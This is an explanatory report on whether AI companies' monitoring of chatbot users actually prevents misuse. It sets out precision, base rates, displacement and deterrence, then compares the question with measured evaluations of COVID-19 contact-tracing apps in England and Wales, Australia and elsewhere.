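# Measuring Whether Monitoring AI Users Prevents Misuse

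## What AI companies monitor, and what it would mean for monitoring to work

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor their users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use software to scan conversations for signs of misuse. They also close accounts, ask some users for identity documents and keep searchable records. At OpenAI, staff read some of what the software flags, and the company reports a small number of users to the police. Misuse means using an AI product to cause or prepare serious harm to others, or to break the rules that guard against such harm. Examples include a person planning a shooting, a criminal group polishing its scam messages and someone opening a new account to get around a ban.

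Both companies publish figures on this work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September of that year, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). These figures measure what the companies did, not how much harm they prevented, and could be the same whether they prevented a lot of harm or almost none.

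### Usage monitoring, identity checks and logging

Usage monitoring is the automated scanning of what users type and do on an AI product, with human review of some flagged cases. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says it uses classifiers, hash-matching, blocklists, and reasoning models. Classifiers are programs trained on examples to score how likely content is to break a rule. Hash-matching reduces an image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, so it finds only images that someone has already catalogued. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI also receives reports from users and outsiders.

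OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI describes monitoring there as the last of four safety steps, after two stages of training and a round of testing before release. This order makes it harder to credit monitoring with a result, because a model trained to refuse a request may already have stopped the user.

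An identity check requires users to prove their identity, age or nationality before they get access. OpenAI occasionally asks for a copy of a government-issued document, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in 2026, and TechRadar quoted the company as saying it did so to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. The user may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital driving licences and student cards. An outside firm, Persona, holds the document and the selfie, and Anthropic sets the rules for their use.

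Age checks can begin with monitoring. ChatGPT uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and an adult wrongly classified as a teenager can prove their age through Persona, as *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes.

If identity checks such as passport scans reduce misuse, they do so indirectly, by making it harder for a banned person to come back or by making people reconsider. The checks don't show what a user intends to type.

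Logging means keeping records of conversations and account activity for a set time so that the company can search them later. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat's text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The case for logging is that some misuse can't be recognized from any single message. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A company can detect such a pattern only if it has kept the earlier messages, or at least some trace of them.

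OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much of a record of users' activity to keep. Under zero data retention, OpenAI deletes some business customers' prompts and the model's answers once it has processed them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may show only across several. Anthropic responded to that problem by requiring 30 days of data retention for business customers who want to use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI instead began testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, while the text stays on the customer's own machines or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Axios compared the two approaches in *OpenAI previews zero-retention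 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### The path of a flagged conversation

OpenAI described its monitoring process in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). It might apply, for example, to a user who asks ChatGPT over several days when a certain courthouse opens, where its guards stand and which rooftops overlook the entrance. Each question has an innocent reading.

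The first safeguard is the model's own reply. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to leave operational detail out of answers to neutral questions. A user seeking such help may therefore get little of use before anyone at the company is aware of them.

The automated tools analyse the conversation and the user's behaviour, and flag the case if they find enough signs of trouble. A trained reviewer then considers the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. Reviewers work under confidentiality rules and have limited access to user information. OpenAI says it uses them because software may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. For example, if the courthouse user had pasted two chapters of a thriller into the same chat, a reviewer would quickly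 recognise that the request was for fiction.

The reviewer can dismiss the case or mark it as low priority. If the user has committed an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. A banned user can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, and they can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI reports a few of these cases to the police, when it judges that there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

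According to Constantin, OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will also be able to automatically end a chat that shows someone fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the person's account after this happens several times.

AI developers know more about their false alarms than about their misses. Some users whom OpenAI bans by mistake appeal, and the company learns of mistaken bans only through those appeals. A user whom a reviewer mistakenly dismisses as harmless has no reason to report the error, so the company learns of it only if he later does something that makes the news or leads the police to contact the company.

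### Activity, detection, prevention and net benefit

People make four kinds of claim about monitoring, and the evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another.

Activity is the number of flags, bans, warnings and reports. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year in the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. The rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, or a few operators registering accounts in bulk. The total also includes bans for breaking the terms of service and for using Claude from a country that Anthropic does not support, so much of it may have little to do with harm.

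Detection is how well the system distinguishes misuse from other activity. Precision and recall together describe it. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, and recall is the share of all misuse that the system flags. Both are needed because a system that flagged every user would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Companies rarely publish the precision or recall of their monitoring, but OpenAI came close with an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, which it announced in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. In early tests with partner companies, the tool flagged 48% fewer images than the method it was compared with, caught the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were twice as likely to be right, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). These figures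 are consistent, since catching the same number with 52% as many flags means precision is about 1.9 times as high. This is a real gain for the innocent people whose pictures no longer reach a reviewer. But precision could have doubled from 4% to 8% or from 45% to 90%, and recall is unknown because nobody counted the abusive images that both methods missed.

Appeals are a poor measure of precision. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. But appeals came to only about 3.5% of bans. A spammer with a thousand accounts will not bother to appeal, and many innocent people will switch to another chatbot instead.

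Showing that monitoring prevented harm requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its 200-odd referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo pointed out that the company gave no comparison with earlier quarters, no number of arrests and no number of users or conversations from which the referrals came. Arrest numbers would help, but they would not prove that monitoring prevented harm, since the police might have caught the same person through a neighbour's phone call.

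The net benefit of monitoring is the misuse it prevents minus the harm it does to users. That harm includes strangers reading private conversations, mistaken bans, possible leaks of identity documents, and people with nothing to hide deciding not to ask some questions. Another harm is function creep, in which data collected for one purpose comes to be used for another. For example, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. Such requests can be lawful and well founded, but the company could not fulfill them if it had kept no data.

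When a company already has a milder method in place, the relevant benefit of a more intrusive one is what it finds that no less intrusive method found or would have found in time. Child-safety reports give a rough idea of how to count this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Hash-matching, which recognises only known images, produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that judges unfamiliar images produced another 2,018, which hash-matching could not have found. So the classifier added about 2,000 reports, minus any that were mistaken. The figure of 11.4 million bans comes with no comparable breakdown.

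### The prevention chain

A ban prevents harm only if several things are true at once. There was a real attempt, the company noticed it in time and stopped it, the attempt would otherwise have succeeded, and the person did not simply carry on somewhere else. Multiplied out:

*harm prevented = attempts × share detected in time × share of those stopped × (1 − share that would have been stopped anyway) × (1 − share displaced) + deterrence*

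Displacement means that blocked users carry on elsewhere, for example on another account, another company's product or a model they can download and run themselves. Deterrence means that people refrain from misuse because they expect to be caught. Each share applies to the cases left over from the previous step. The result is a number of attempts. Estimating harm would require weighting each attempt by its seriousness, since preventing one massacre matters more than preventing many spam accounts.

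All the values in the following example are invented.

| Step | Invented value | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| People attempt misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The company detects them in time | 60% | 600 |
| It stops those it has detected | 70% | 420 |
| They would have failed anyway | 25% | 315 |
| They carry on elsewhere | 50% | about 158 |

The company can truthfully report 420 disruptions. Leaving deterrence aside, it has prevented about 158 attempts, but it can't learn that figure from its own records. The first three rows cover events on its own servers, which staff can count, except for the attempts they never noticed. The last two rows concern what would have happened without the monitoring and what banned users did after they left.

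Those two rows can greatly change the answer. If 10% of the 420 disrupted attempts would have failed anyway and 20% of the rest carried on elsewhere, the company prevented about 302 attempts. If the percentages were 60% and 80%, it prevented about 34. The published total would be 420 in both cases, even though the company prevented about nine times as many attempts in the first.

The share that would have failed anyway is probably not small. It includes users whom the model had already refused, plots that other people would have reported, and plans that were never going to work. Displacement certainly occurs, but its size is unknown. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after earlier enforcement and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other AI models. The company also said it was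 increasingly finding malicious users who seemed to work with several models at once. Losing one account may set such a group back by an afternoon, but the interruption itself might be enough to stop a lone, impulsive person.

Deterrence is not part of the multiplication because it concerns attempts that never took place. It makes the published counts even harder to interpret, since a programme that deters more people will have fewer to ban, and its activity figures will fall as it improves. Estimates of deterrence also need to avoid counting the same person twice. Someone who avoids ChatGPT because he has heard about the monitoring may appear deterred to OpenAI when he has in fact switched to an unmonitored model he downloaded.

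### Rare events and false alarms

The chain deals with real attempts. Most of the people whom a monitoring system touches have attempted nothing, and the reason is arithmetic. The base rate is the share of all users or conversations that are really misuse. Precision depends on it at least as much as on the quality of the detector:

*precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)*

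The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users whom the system flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product has one billion users and that 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning serious harm. A very good detector with 90% recall flags 900 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about one million innocent users, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning serious harm.

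A stricter threshold would still leave most flags wrong, and it would miss more planners. Suppose it cuts false alarms a hundredfold, to 10,000 people, but lowers recall to 50%. Precision rises to about 5%, and the detector misses 500 of the 1,000 planners instead of 100. For even half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

How often a detector's flags are correct depends on how common the misuse is. If one user in a thousand were running scams, nearly half the users the original detector flagged would be scammers. Flags are least reliable for the rarest and most serious harms, which companies tend to cite when they explain why they monitor. OpenAI's April statement, for example, opened with mass shootings and bombing attempts.

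This is why human review matters so much. The software has already screened out nearly everyone else, so about one in 1,100 of the people reviewers see is a planner, rather than one in a million. If reviewers correctly keep 90% of the real cases and wrongly keep one in a thousand of the false ones, they end up with 810 planners and about 1,000 innocent people, which raises precision from under 0.1% to about 45%. If they wrongly keep one in a hundred of the false ones, precision is only about 7%. Overall recall falls to 81% in both cases because reviewers miss some of the real cases the software flagged, and the prevention chain should use this lower figure.

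The improvement comes with a loss of privacy that is hard to avoid. A reviewer who saw only the sentence that triggered the classifier would tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Reviewers do better because they also read the surrounding conversation and earlier chats, including whatever the user said about their health or marriage. In the example, they read the chats of about a million people who were not planning any misuse. At ten minutes a case, this would keep roughly a hundred people busy full time for a year.

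A company can reduce the number of flagged chats that people read by putting a second automated filter in front of the reviewers, though the second filter will miss some real cases too. OpenAI has argued that conversations with AI deserve the sort of protection that the law gives to privileged ones, with exceptions: software would watch for serious misuse, and people might review the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. How much this limits human review depends on how many flags count as critical. OpenAI did not give that number in its April statement or in its description of content moderation a week later.

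### The comparison with contact tracing

Epidemiologists have already tried to measure a benefit of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments introduced contact tracing apps, which recorded when phones had been near each other, or where they had been, and warned people who had been close to someone infected. The apps gathered data from very large numbers of people, few of whom were about to infect anyone at any given moment. They were meant to prevent infections, and nobody can directly observe an infection that did not occur. Health authorities could also compare the apps with less intrusive methods, such as telephone interviews. Measurement was easier for the epidemiologists in two respects, though. They could confirm an infection with a laboratory test, whereas no test confirms that a man asking about rooftops meant to shoot from one. A virus also does not try to avoid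 detection, while AI users who learn that a company is monitoring them may open a second account, reword their questions or switch to a downloadable model.

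## The NHS COVID-19 app: a low-intrusion system with a measured benefit

The National Health Service (NHS) launched its contact tracing app, the NHS COVID-19 app, in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Installation was voluntary, and the app gave the government no list of who had met whom. Epidemiologists could still estimate how many infections it prevented. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) gives two estimates for the period up to the end of December 2020, 284,000 cases averted by one method and 594,000 by another. England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in that period.

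Both figures are uncertain. Twelve of the thirteen researchers had worked on the app or advised the government about it, and the health department that ran the app partly funded the study. But the researchers published their code, and the paper went through peer review at *Nature*. The figures also at least estimate the right thing, which is how many more people would have fallen ill without the app.

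### How phones matched contacts without a central list

The NHS had first built a different app. Under its centralised design, phones uploaded their records to a remote server, which looked for matches when a user developed symptoms. The NHS tested that version on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. It had technical problems, and the data protection regulator had unresolved privacy concerns. In June the government switched to a framework that Apple and Google had built into their phones' operating systems. This account comes from *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025). Thompson ran the app from June to October 2020 and gave the statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

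The Apple and Google framework is decentralised, so the matching happens on the phones. Suppose Alice and Ben sit next to each other on a train, and both have the app. Their phones continually broadcast short codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive for some days before deleting them. If Alice tests positive, the app asks her permission to warn her contacts. If she agrees, her phone uploads the keys from which it generated its own codes, but not the codes it received from others. Every other phone regularly downloads the list of such keys and checks it against its stored codes. Ben's phone finds a match and estimates how close the two phones were and for how long. If the contact was risky enough, roughly 15 minutes within two metres, the app tells Ben to quarantine.

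Ben doesn't learn that the warning came from Alice, and the server never receives a record that they met. Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), a protocol that Carmela Troncoso and colleagues published in 2020, works on the same principle.

The health authorities did receive one packet of data a day from each active phone. It contained nothing that identified the user or linked it to the previous day's packet. Analysts could use the packets to count active users, positive tests and people in quarantine by postcode district, the first half of a British postcode, which users entered when they installed the app. Phones also needed permission from a central server before showing a warning, so the NHS could count the warnings. It knew roughly how many people in a district had received one, but not who they were, whom they had met or whether they stayed at home.

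### How often the warnings were right

About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly in those first months. About 560,000 of them tested positive, and 72% of these agreed to warn their contacts. Wymant and colleagues reported that this led to about 1.7 million notifications, or 4.2 for each infected person who agreed. The NHS's manual tracing, in which staff interviewed infected people and got in touch with their contacts, reached 1.8 contacts per case.

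About 6% of the people the app notified reported a positive test during their quarantine or in the two weeks after it. This share, which epidemiologists call the secondary attack rate, is also a rough measure of precision. The rate was 6.9% for close contacts whom manual tracers reached, so the app was about as accurate as manual tracing, and it found more people per case.

The true precision was higher, since some infected people never took a test. At the time, people without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test, even after a warning. The Office for National Statistics tested random samples of the population and estimated that there were between 1.5 and 3 infections for every reported case. If the same ratio held for people who received warnings, between 9% and 18% of them were infected, so most warnings would still have been false alarms.

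Even a perfect distance sensor would have produced mainly false alarms, because most people who spend 15 minutes near an infected person don't catch the virus. According to Thompson, the app's distance algorithm scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of close contacts from others. But the warnings did pick out people at much higher risk than average. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) compared notified users with randomly chosen adults in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. In May 2021, when the virus was rare, notified users were about 26 times as likely to report a positive test as a randomly chosen adult was to test positive. The ratio was at least two throughout the app's first year.

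### An estimate built up from the notifications

The lower of the two estimates starts from the warnings themselves. For each day, Wymant and colleagues multiplied five quantities:

*cases averted = notifications × share of recipients infected × share of their transmission still preventable × effectiveness of quarantine × size of the onward chain*

The notification count came from the phones' requests to the server, and the share infected was the 6%.

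The third factor depends on timing, because a warning can only prevent infections that the recipient hasn't yet caused. People who passed the virus on did so, on average, about 5.5 days after catching it. By December 2020, the average warning came before about 90% of onward transmission.

Nobody knew how well people complied with quarantine. In one series of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, although 65% had intended to. Other surveys found adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues chose a value in between, assuming that 45.5% of recipients complied fully and another 31% complied half as effectively, which makes quarantine 61% effective overall (0.455 + 0.31 × 0.5).

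The last factor is the number of further infections each recipient would have caused, directly or through the people they infected. As a rough calculation, if 6% of the 1.7 million recipients were infected, that is about 102,000 people, and 61% effectiveness is equivalent to fully isolating about 62,000 of them. For the total to reach 284,000 averted cases, timing and onward infections must together multiply that figure by about 4.6. Most of the averted cases would therefore have been people the recipients never met.

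It makes sense to count the later infections, because preventing one infection in early October also prevents all those that would have followed from it by Christmas. But they are the hardest part of the estimate to check. Wymant and colleagues treated each local epidemic as separate from the others and assumed that the additional cases would not have changed its course. A worse October might have frightened people into staying at home or brought an earlier lockdown, which would have prevented some of those cases even without the app.

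When the researchers varied their assumptions, the estimate ranged from 108,000 to 450,000.

### A comparison of neighbouring areas

The higher estimate compares places where many people used the app with places where fewer did, so it needs no figures for compliance, timing or onward chains of infection.

England and Wales have 338 local authority areas of the type Wymant and colleagues used. In the middle half of these areas, app uptake ranged from 24.2% to 32.4% of the population. National testing provided case counts for each area, including people without the app.

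Comparing all 338 with one another would have been misleading, since a Welsh valley and a London borough differ in almost everything that affects an epidemic. The researchers compared each area only with its matched neighbours. These had to share a border with it and to have had a similar number of cases per head before the app came out, meaning that both fell in the same fifth of the country. Then they fitted an equation to the differences:

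*difference in log(cases per head) = a × difference in rural or urban character + b × difference in local GDP + c × difference in poverty + d × difference in app uptake + unexplained remainder*

The analysis used logarithms because epidemics grow by multiplication. The estimate of *d* was about −0.023, which means each additional percentage point of uptake was associated with about 2.3% fewer cases (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 3.0%).

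The estimate of total averted cases compares each area's cases with the number expected if only 15% of its people had used the app. An area with 28% uptake is 13 points above that level, and exp(0.023 × 13) is about 1.35, so it would have had about 35% more cases at 15% uptake. Across the country, the differences add up to 594,000 averted cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

The researchers used 15% uptake as the baseline, rather than zero, because they assumed that the app did almost nothing at low uptake. The app can record a contact only if both people have it. If users and non-users mix at random, two people who meet will both have the app about 8% of the time at 28% uptake, but only about 2% at 15%. The assumption is cautious, because a baseline of zero would have produced a much larger estimate of the app's benefit from the same equation.

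### What else differed between the areas

No one assigned the app to some areas and withheld it from others. People who installed it differed from people who didn't, and areas with high uptake were richer and more rural and had less poverty. The equation adjusts for those differences, but not directly for things nobody measured, such as mask-wearing and social distancing.

Wymant and colleagues looked for such hidden differences with what they called a placebo analysis. They tested whether case numbers from before the launch, when the app could not have had any effect, were related to later uptake. They were, so in a naive comparison, differences that already existed would have looked like effects of the app. The relationship disappeared when the researchers ranked areas by earlier case numbers and compared only those in the same fifth.

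The placebo analysis is a good check, but it only covers the period before the app launched. Local restrictions, a national lockdown, Christmas and the more infectious Alpha variant all came afterwards. People in richer areas can probably work from home more easily when cases rise, which may have mattered little before the autumn wave and a lot during it. The placebo analysis would not have picked this up.

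The researchers also tried other ways of grouping the areas. Over the whole period, these gave reductions in cases of between 2.8% and 4.4% for each point of uptake, so the published headline estimate was not the largest they found. For the first phase alone, up to early November, one method gave a result in the opposite direction, with cases about 1% higher for each additional point of uptake. When the researchers adjusted for how well local manual tracers were doing, to separate the app's contribution from theirs, the estimated reduction was 3.7%, with an interval from 0.3% to 7.0%, which is compatible with a very large benefit or with hardly any.

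Some of the better evidence comes from what Kendall and colleagues call an unintended experiment. On 29 October 2020 the NHS lowered the app's risk threshold for warnings, and the number of warnings per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9. If app use were only a sign of wealth or caution, this increase should have made little difference to the gap between high-uptake and low-uptake areas. In the comparison of neighbours, the effect of each point of uptake rose from 1.1% to 2.7%, a factor of about 2.4. Kendall and colleagues point out that the other estimate rose by a similar factor, but that proves little because the number of notifications is one of its inputs.

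It also wasn't a clean experiment, because the lockdown began about a week after the change and Alpha spread soon afterwards. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap as well. The comparison of areas is fairly good evidence that the app prevented infections, but much weaker evidence of how many it prevented.

### Why one estimate is twice the other

| | Built up from notifications | Neighbouring areas compared |
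|---|---|---|
| Cases averted, up to the end of December 2020 | 284,000 | 594,000 |
| Range | 108,000 to 450,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |
| Share of the cases that would otherwise have occurred | 13% | 24% |
| Deaths averted | 4,200 | 8,700 |
| Fewer cases for each additional point of uptake | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| May be too low because | it counts only what people did after a warning | it gives the app no credit for the first 15 points of uptake |
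| May be too high because | compliance and onward chains are partly guesswork | high-uptake areas may have been safer for other reasons |

Wymant and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. The areas may have differed in some way that the adjustments missed, in which case the comparison of neighbours overstates the benefit. Or the app may have worked in ways that the notifications don't capture. Users who knew that their phones were measuring distance, and that a close contact might mean days at home, may have stayed further away from other people. This would be much like deterrence in AI monitoring. It would lower an area's case numbers, but the count of notifications wouldn't show it.

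The researchers thought the truth most likely lay between the two figures. The ranges overlap from 317,000 to 450,000. The gap matters less than it might seem for judging whether the app was worth having, because even the bottom of the lower range is more than 100,000 cases averted.

### The first year, and Canada

Kendall and colleagues extended the notification-based estimate to September 2021. Over that year, users reported about 2.1 million positive tests through the app, and phones issued about 7 million warnings. Their central estimate is that the app averted 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000).

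To estimate the app's unique contribution, Kendall and colleagues used a stricter standard than the earlier study. If someone received a warning on Tuesday and developed a cough on Thursday, they attributed to the app only the contacts that person avoided between the two. They did the same if a manual tracer phoned or a friend passed on the news. There was little data on when people found out by other means, so the researchers had to choose plausible values.

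The researchers also had to guess how much people notified by the app cut their risky contacts. They assumed 60% until mid-May 2021 and 40% after that, when the Delta variant had arrived, public opinion had shifted and the rules were changing. The published range comes from varying these percentages, so it isn't a confidence interval and doesn't cover every way the model might be wrong. For example, it doesn't allow for the possibility that the government would have imposed different restrictions, or the same ones at different times, without the app.

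The one-year figure of 1 million comes from the notification model alone. Kendall and colleagues could not check it by repeating the comparison of neighbouring areas, because by the spring of 2021 people were moving around the country again, and immunity from vaccines and past infections varied from place to place.

In June and July 2021, the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from a peak of 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues suggest the warnings and the bad press as a possible reason for the fall.

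*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Canada's national app averted at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021, a far smaller benefit than the British estimate. The Canadian result is only weak evidence that such apps can work, because it relies on much the same chain of factors as the British model and would share its errors. Wymant and colleagues also cite Swiss and Spanish studies, but only as evidence that the apps there worked technically, which does not show that they prevented many infections.

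Uptake probably explains part of the difference between countries. Before the NHS app launched, Thompson's team found that adoption abroad ranged from 3% in Italy to 24% in Australia. By mid-October 2020, about 36% of adults in England and Wales had downloaded the NHS app. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* reports that uptake elsewhere was commonly disappointing, even though surveys before the launches had suggested strong public support.

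### What the app cost

According to Thompson, developing and running the app cost £12 million from July to October 2020 and was forecast to cost another £11 million from November to March. Dividing the £23 million total by the number of deaths averted by the end of December gives about £2,600 to £5,500 per death averted. That is very cheap, and including the deaths averted from January to March would make the figure slightly lower.

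But the app's £23 million budget leaves out most of the burden on users. By the lower estimate, it took about six notifications to avert one case and about 400 to avert one death. Each notification was a request to stay at home, usually sent to somebody who never tested positive, and some of the people notified lost wages. The budget also excludes spending on the abandoned first app and on the tests that every warning depended on. Kendall and colleagues caution that their estimates have limits that make them difficult to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

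The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry found the overall system costly and badly prepared, and the apps hard to use for people with little access to digital technology. Thompson had told the Inquiry that Apple and Google's framework did not run on iPhones older than the 6S, and that about 80% of smartphones in use could run the app. The people the app missed were therefore not a random selection.

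In the same statement Thompson thanked his colleagues for their part in "preventing 9,600 deaths". That number is the middle of a wide range produced by a model, a caveat that is easily lost when an estimate is quoted outside its original paper. Still, much of the British response had no such estimate. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, identified data collection and evaluation as a shortfall, and poor access to real-time data had made it very hard for local areas to monitor whether their measures worked, according to ADPH (2026), the association of the country's directors of public health.

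### What made the benefit measurable

The comparison of areas depended on infection counts from testing centres, which covered both users and non-users of the app. With only the app's own log of warnings and positive tests, researchers could have described its activity in detail but learned little about what would have happened without it. AI companies are mostly in that position, since nobody keeps a general count of attempted misuse.

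Uptake also had to vary, and it did because the app was voluntary. This made the app less intrusive and, by accident, easier to evaluate. If the government had put it on every phone on the same day, there would have been no low-uptake areas to serve as a baseline. But people chose for themselves whether to use the app, and most of the doubts about the comparison come from that. A company that switches on a new classifier for all its users at once also lacks such a baseline, though it could create a better one by introducing the classifier in stages.

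Somebody also had to decide in advance which data to collect. The daily packets existed partly so that researchers could evaluate the app, and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, approved and published the list of fields. The postcode district was probably the most useful field for evaluation. Half a postcode reveals very little about an individual, but without it nobody could have matched app use to local case numbers.

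The privacy design made the infection rate among warned users harder to measure. A phone's packets were not linked from one day to the next, so Wymant and colleagues could not follow each person from a warning to a positive test and count the cases directly. They knew how many phones received warnings each day, and how many reported a positive test after a recent warning. Using these two series and an estimate of the usual delay between the events, they found that a rate of 6% fitted best, or between 5% and 7% when they changed the assumptions.

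Other gaps in the data caused more difficulty. Kendall and colleagues could not tell how many of the people warned by the app had also heard from a manual tracer, and a user who entered positive tests on several days might be counted more than once. The number of users was also uncertain because early packets went missing or arrived twice. After an update fixed this in December 2020, the count settled at about 13.5 million, well below the 16.5 million in the earlier study.

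A central database of contacts would have filled some of these gaps, but not the largest, which is how much people changed their behaviour after a warning. Measuring that would have required tracking their movements or surveying a good sample of them, and a survey is far less intrusive. The Isle of Wight trial of the centralised version could not isolate the app's effect either. The epidemic there improved markedly after the trial, but the island had received the app together with the rest of the new testing and tracing service, and there was no data to separate their effects.

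Privacy may also have increased the benefit. When Thompson's team trialled the second app in Newham, a diverse borough of London, people often said they hadn't installed it because they doubted its privacy or distrusted the government. Thompson concluded that confidence in privacy was critical to adoption. This is his informed opinion, not a finding, since he had helped to build the private version and had no rival app to compare it with. But the app records a contact only when both people have it, so losing even a modest share of users would have reduced its effect considerably.

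## Contact tracing in Australia, Israel and Singapore: did more intrusion bring more benefit?

Australia, Israel and Singapore gave their authorities more information than the NHS app gave the British government. Australia and Singapore used Bluetooth apps, like the NHS app, but their health officials could see whom a user had met when that user tested positive. In Israel's main programme, the internal security service used the location records of the country's mobile phones, rather than an app, to work out who had been near an infected person.

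If the extra data improved tracing, these systems should have found infected people whom telephone interviews missed. Researchers counted such people carefully in Australia, and officials counted them less carefully in Israel. The evidence from Singapore is much thinner.

### COVIDSafe: 17 additional contacts in six months

The Australian government launched its app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020. Phones with the app exchanged coded signals and kept them for 21 days. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the phone's records, they went to a national database. Public health staff could then see the names or aliases, phone numbers, postcodes and age ranges of people whose phones had been nearby. They could also see when the phones had been near each other and for how long, but not where. Staff compared this list with what the patient had told them in an interview, and asked people to quarantine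 only if they judged them to be close contacts.

Vogt, Haire and colleagues, in *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* (2022), studied the app in Australia's most populous state from May to November 2020. They included everyone over 12 who had caught the virus locally, except those in quarantine for their whole infectious period. They recorded what the app suggested for each patient and how staff assessed it.

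| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 619 |
| Patients who had used the app while infectious | 137 |
| Patients whose app data staff opened | 92 |
| Patients for whom the app suggested at least one contact | 32 |
| People the app suggested | 205 |
| Suggested people whom staff judged to be close contacts | 79 |
| Close contacts whom manual tracing had not found | 17 |
| Those 17 who turned out to be infected | 0 |

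Of the app's 205 suggestions, 79 were right, a precision of 39%. Unlike the NHS app's 6%, this figure counts a suggestion as right if the person had been a close contact, whether or not they were infected. The wrong suggestions included neighbours in blocks of flats, customers in adjoining restaurants and people waiting in separate cars at a drive-through testing clinic.

The central database did help here, because staff could reject the 126 wrong suggestions before anyone had to quarantine. An app that sent warnings automatically would have told all 205 people to stay at home. But staff said the checking sometimes delayed their calls to real contacts, and that the app never made tracing faster.

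Recall was about 15%, though this figure is less certain. Nobody had recorded which of the contacts found by interview had the app, so Vogt and colleagues assumed that contacts were as likely to use the app as patients were. On that assumption, 236 contacts between August and early November should have had it, and the app identified 35 of them. If fewer had it, recall was higher than 15%. The app could not detect contacts who didn't have it, and its 79 correct suggestions were only 0.3% of the more than 25,300 close contacts in the state.

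Low uptake was one reason for the poor result. Only 22% of patients had used the app, although 44% of adults in a national survey in June said they had downloaded it. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* reports a similar gap between people's wide acceptance of tracking before the launch and what they did afterwards. An earlier modelling study had projected that cases would fall by 25% if 27% of the population downloaded the app. The app also worked badly in the background and missed many contacts on iPhones.

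The other reason was that manual tracers left the app little to find. New South Wales had between three and four eligible cases a day, and its tracers identified about 41 close contacts for each, while tracers in England and Wales reached 1.8. The app's unique contribution of 17 contacts therefore reflects the quality of the interviews as much as that of the app. The app might have found more in a state with overwhelmed tracers.

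The federal government commissioned a consultancy, Abt Associates, to evaluate the app, and the firm delivered the Australian Department of Health's *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021) in March 2021. The government released a heavily redacted version in July, and a newspaper later obtained a fuller one through a freedom of information review. *Independent COVIDSafe app evaluation finds it ineffective and inefficient* (McDonald, 2021) reports that the evaluators found the app had identified no new contacts in Victoria or Queensland up to November 2020. The Victorian result is more informative because the state had a large outbreak that winter and its contact tracers were under strain.

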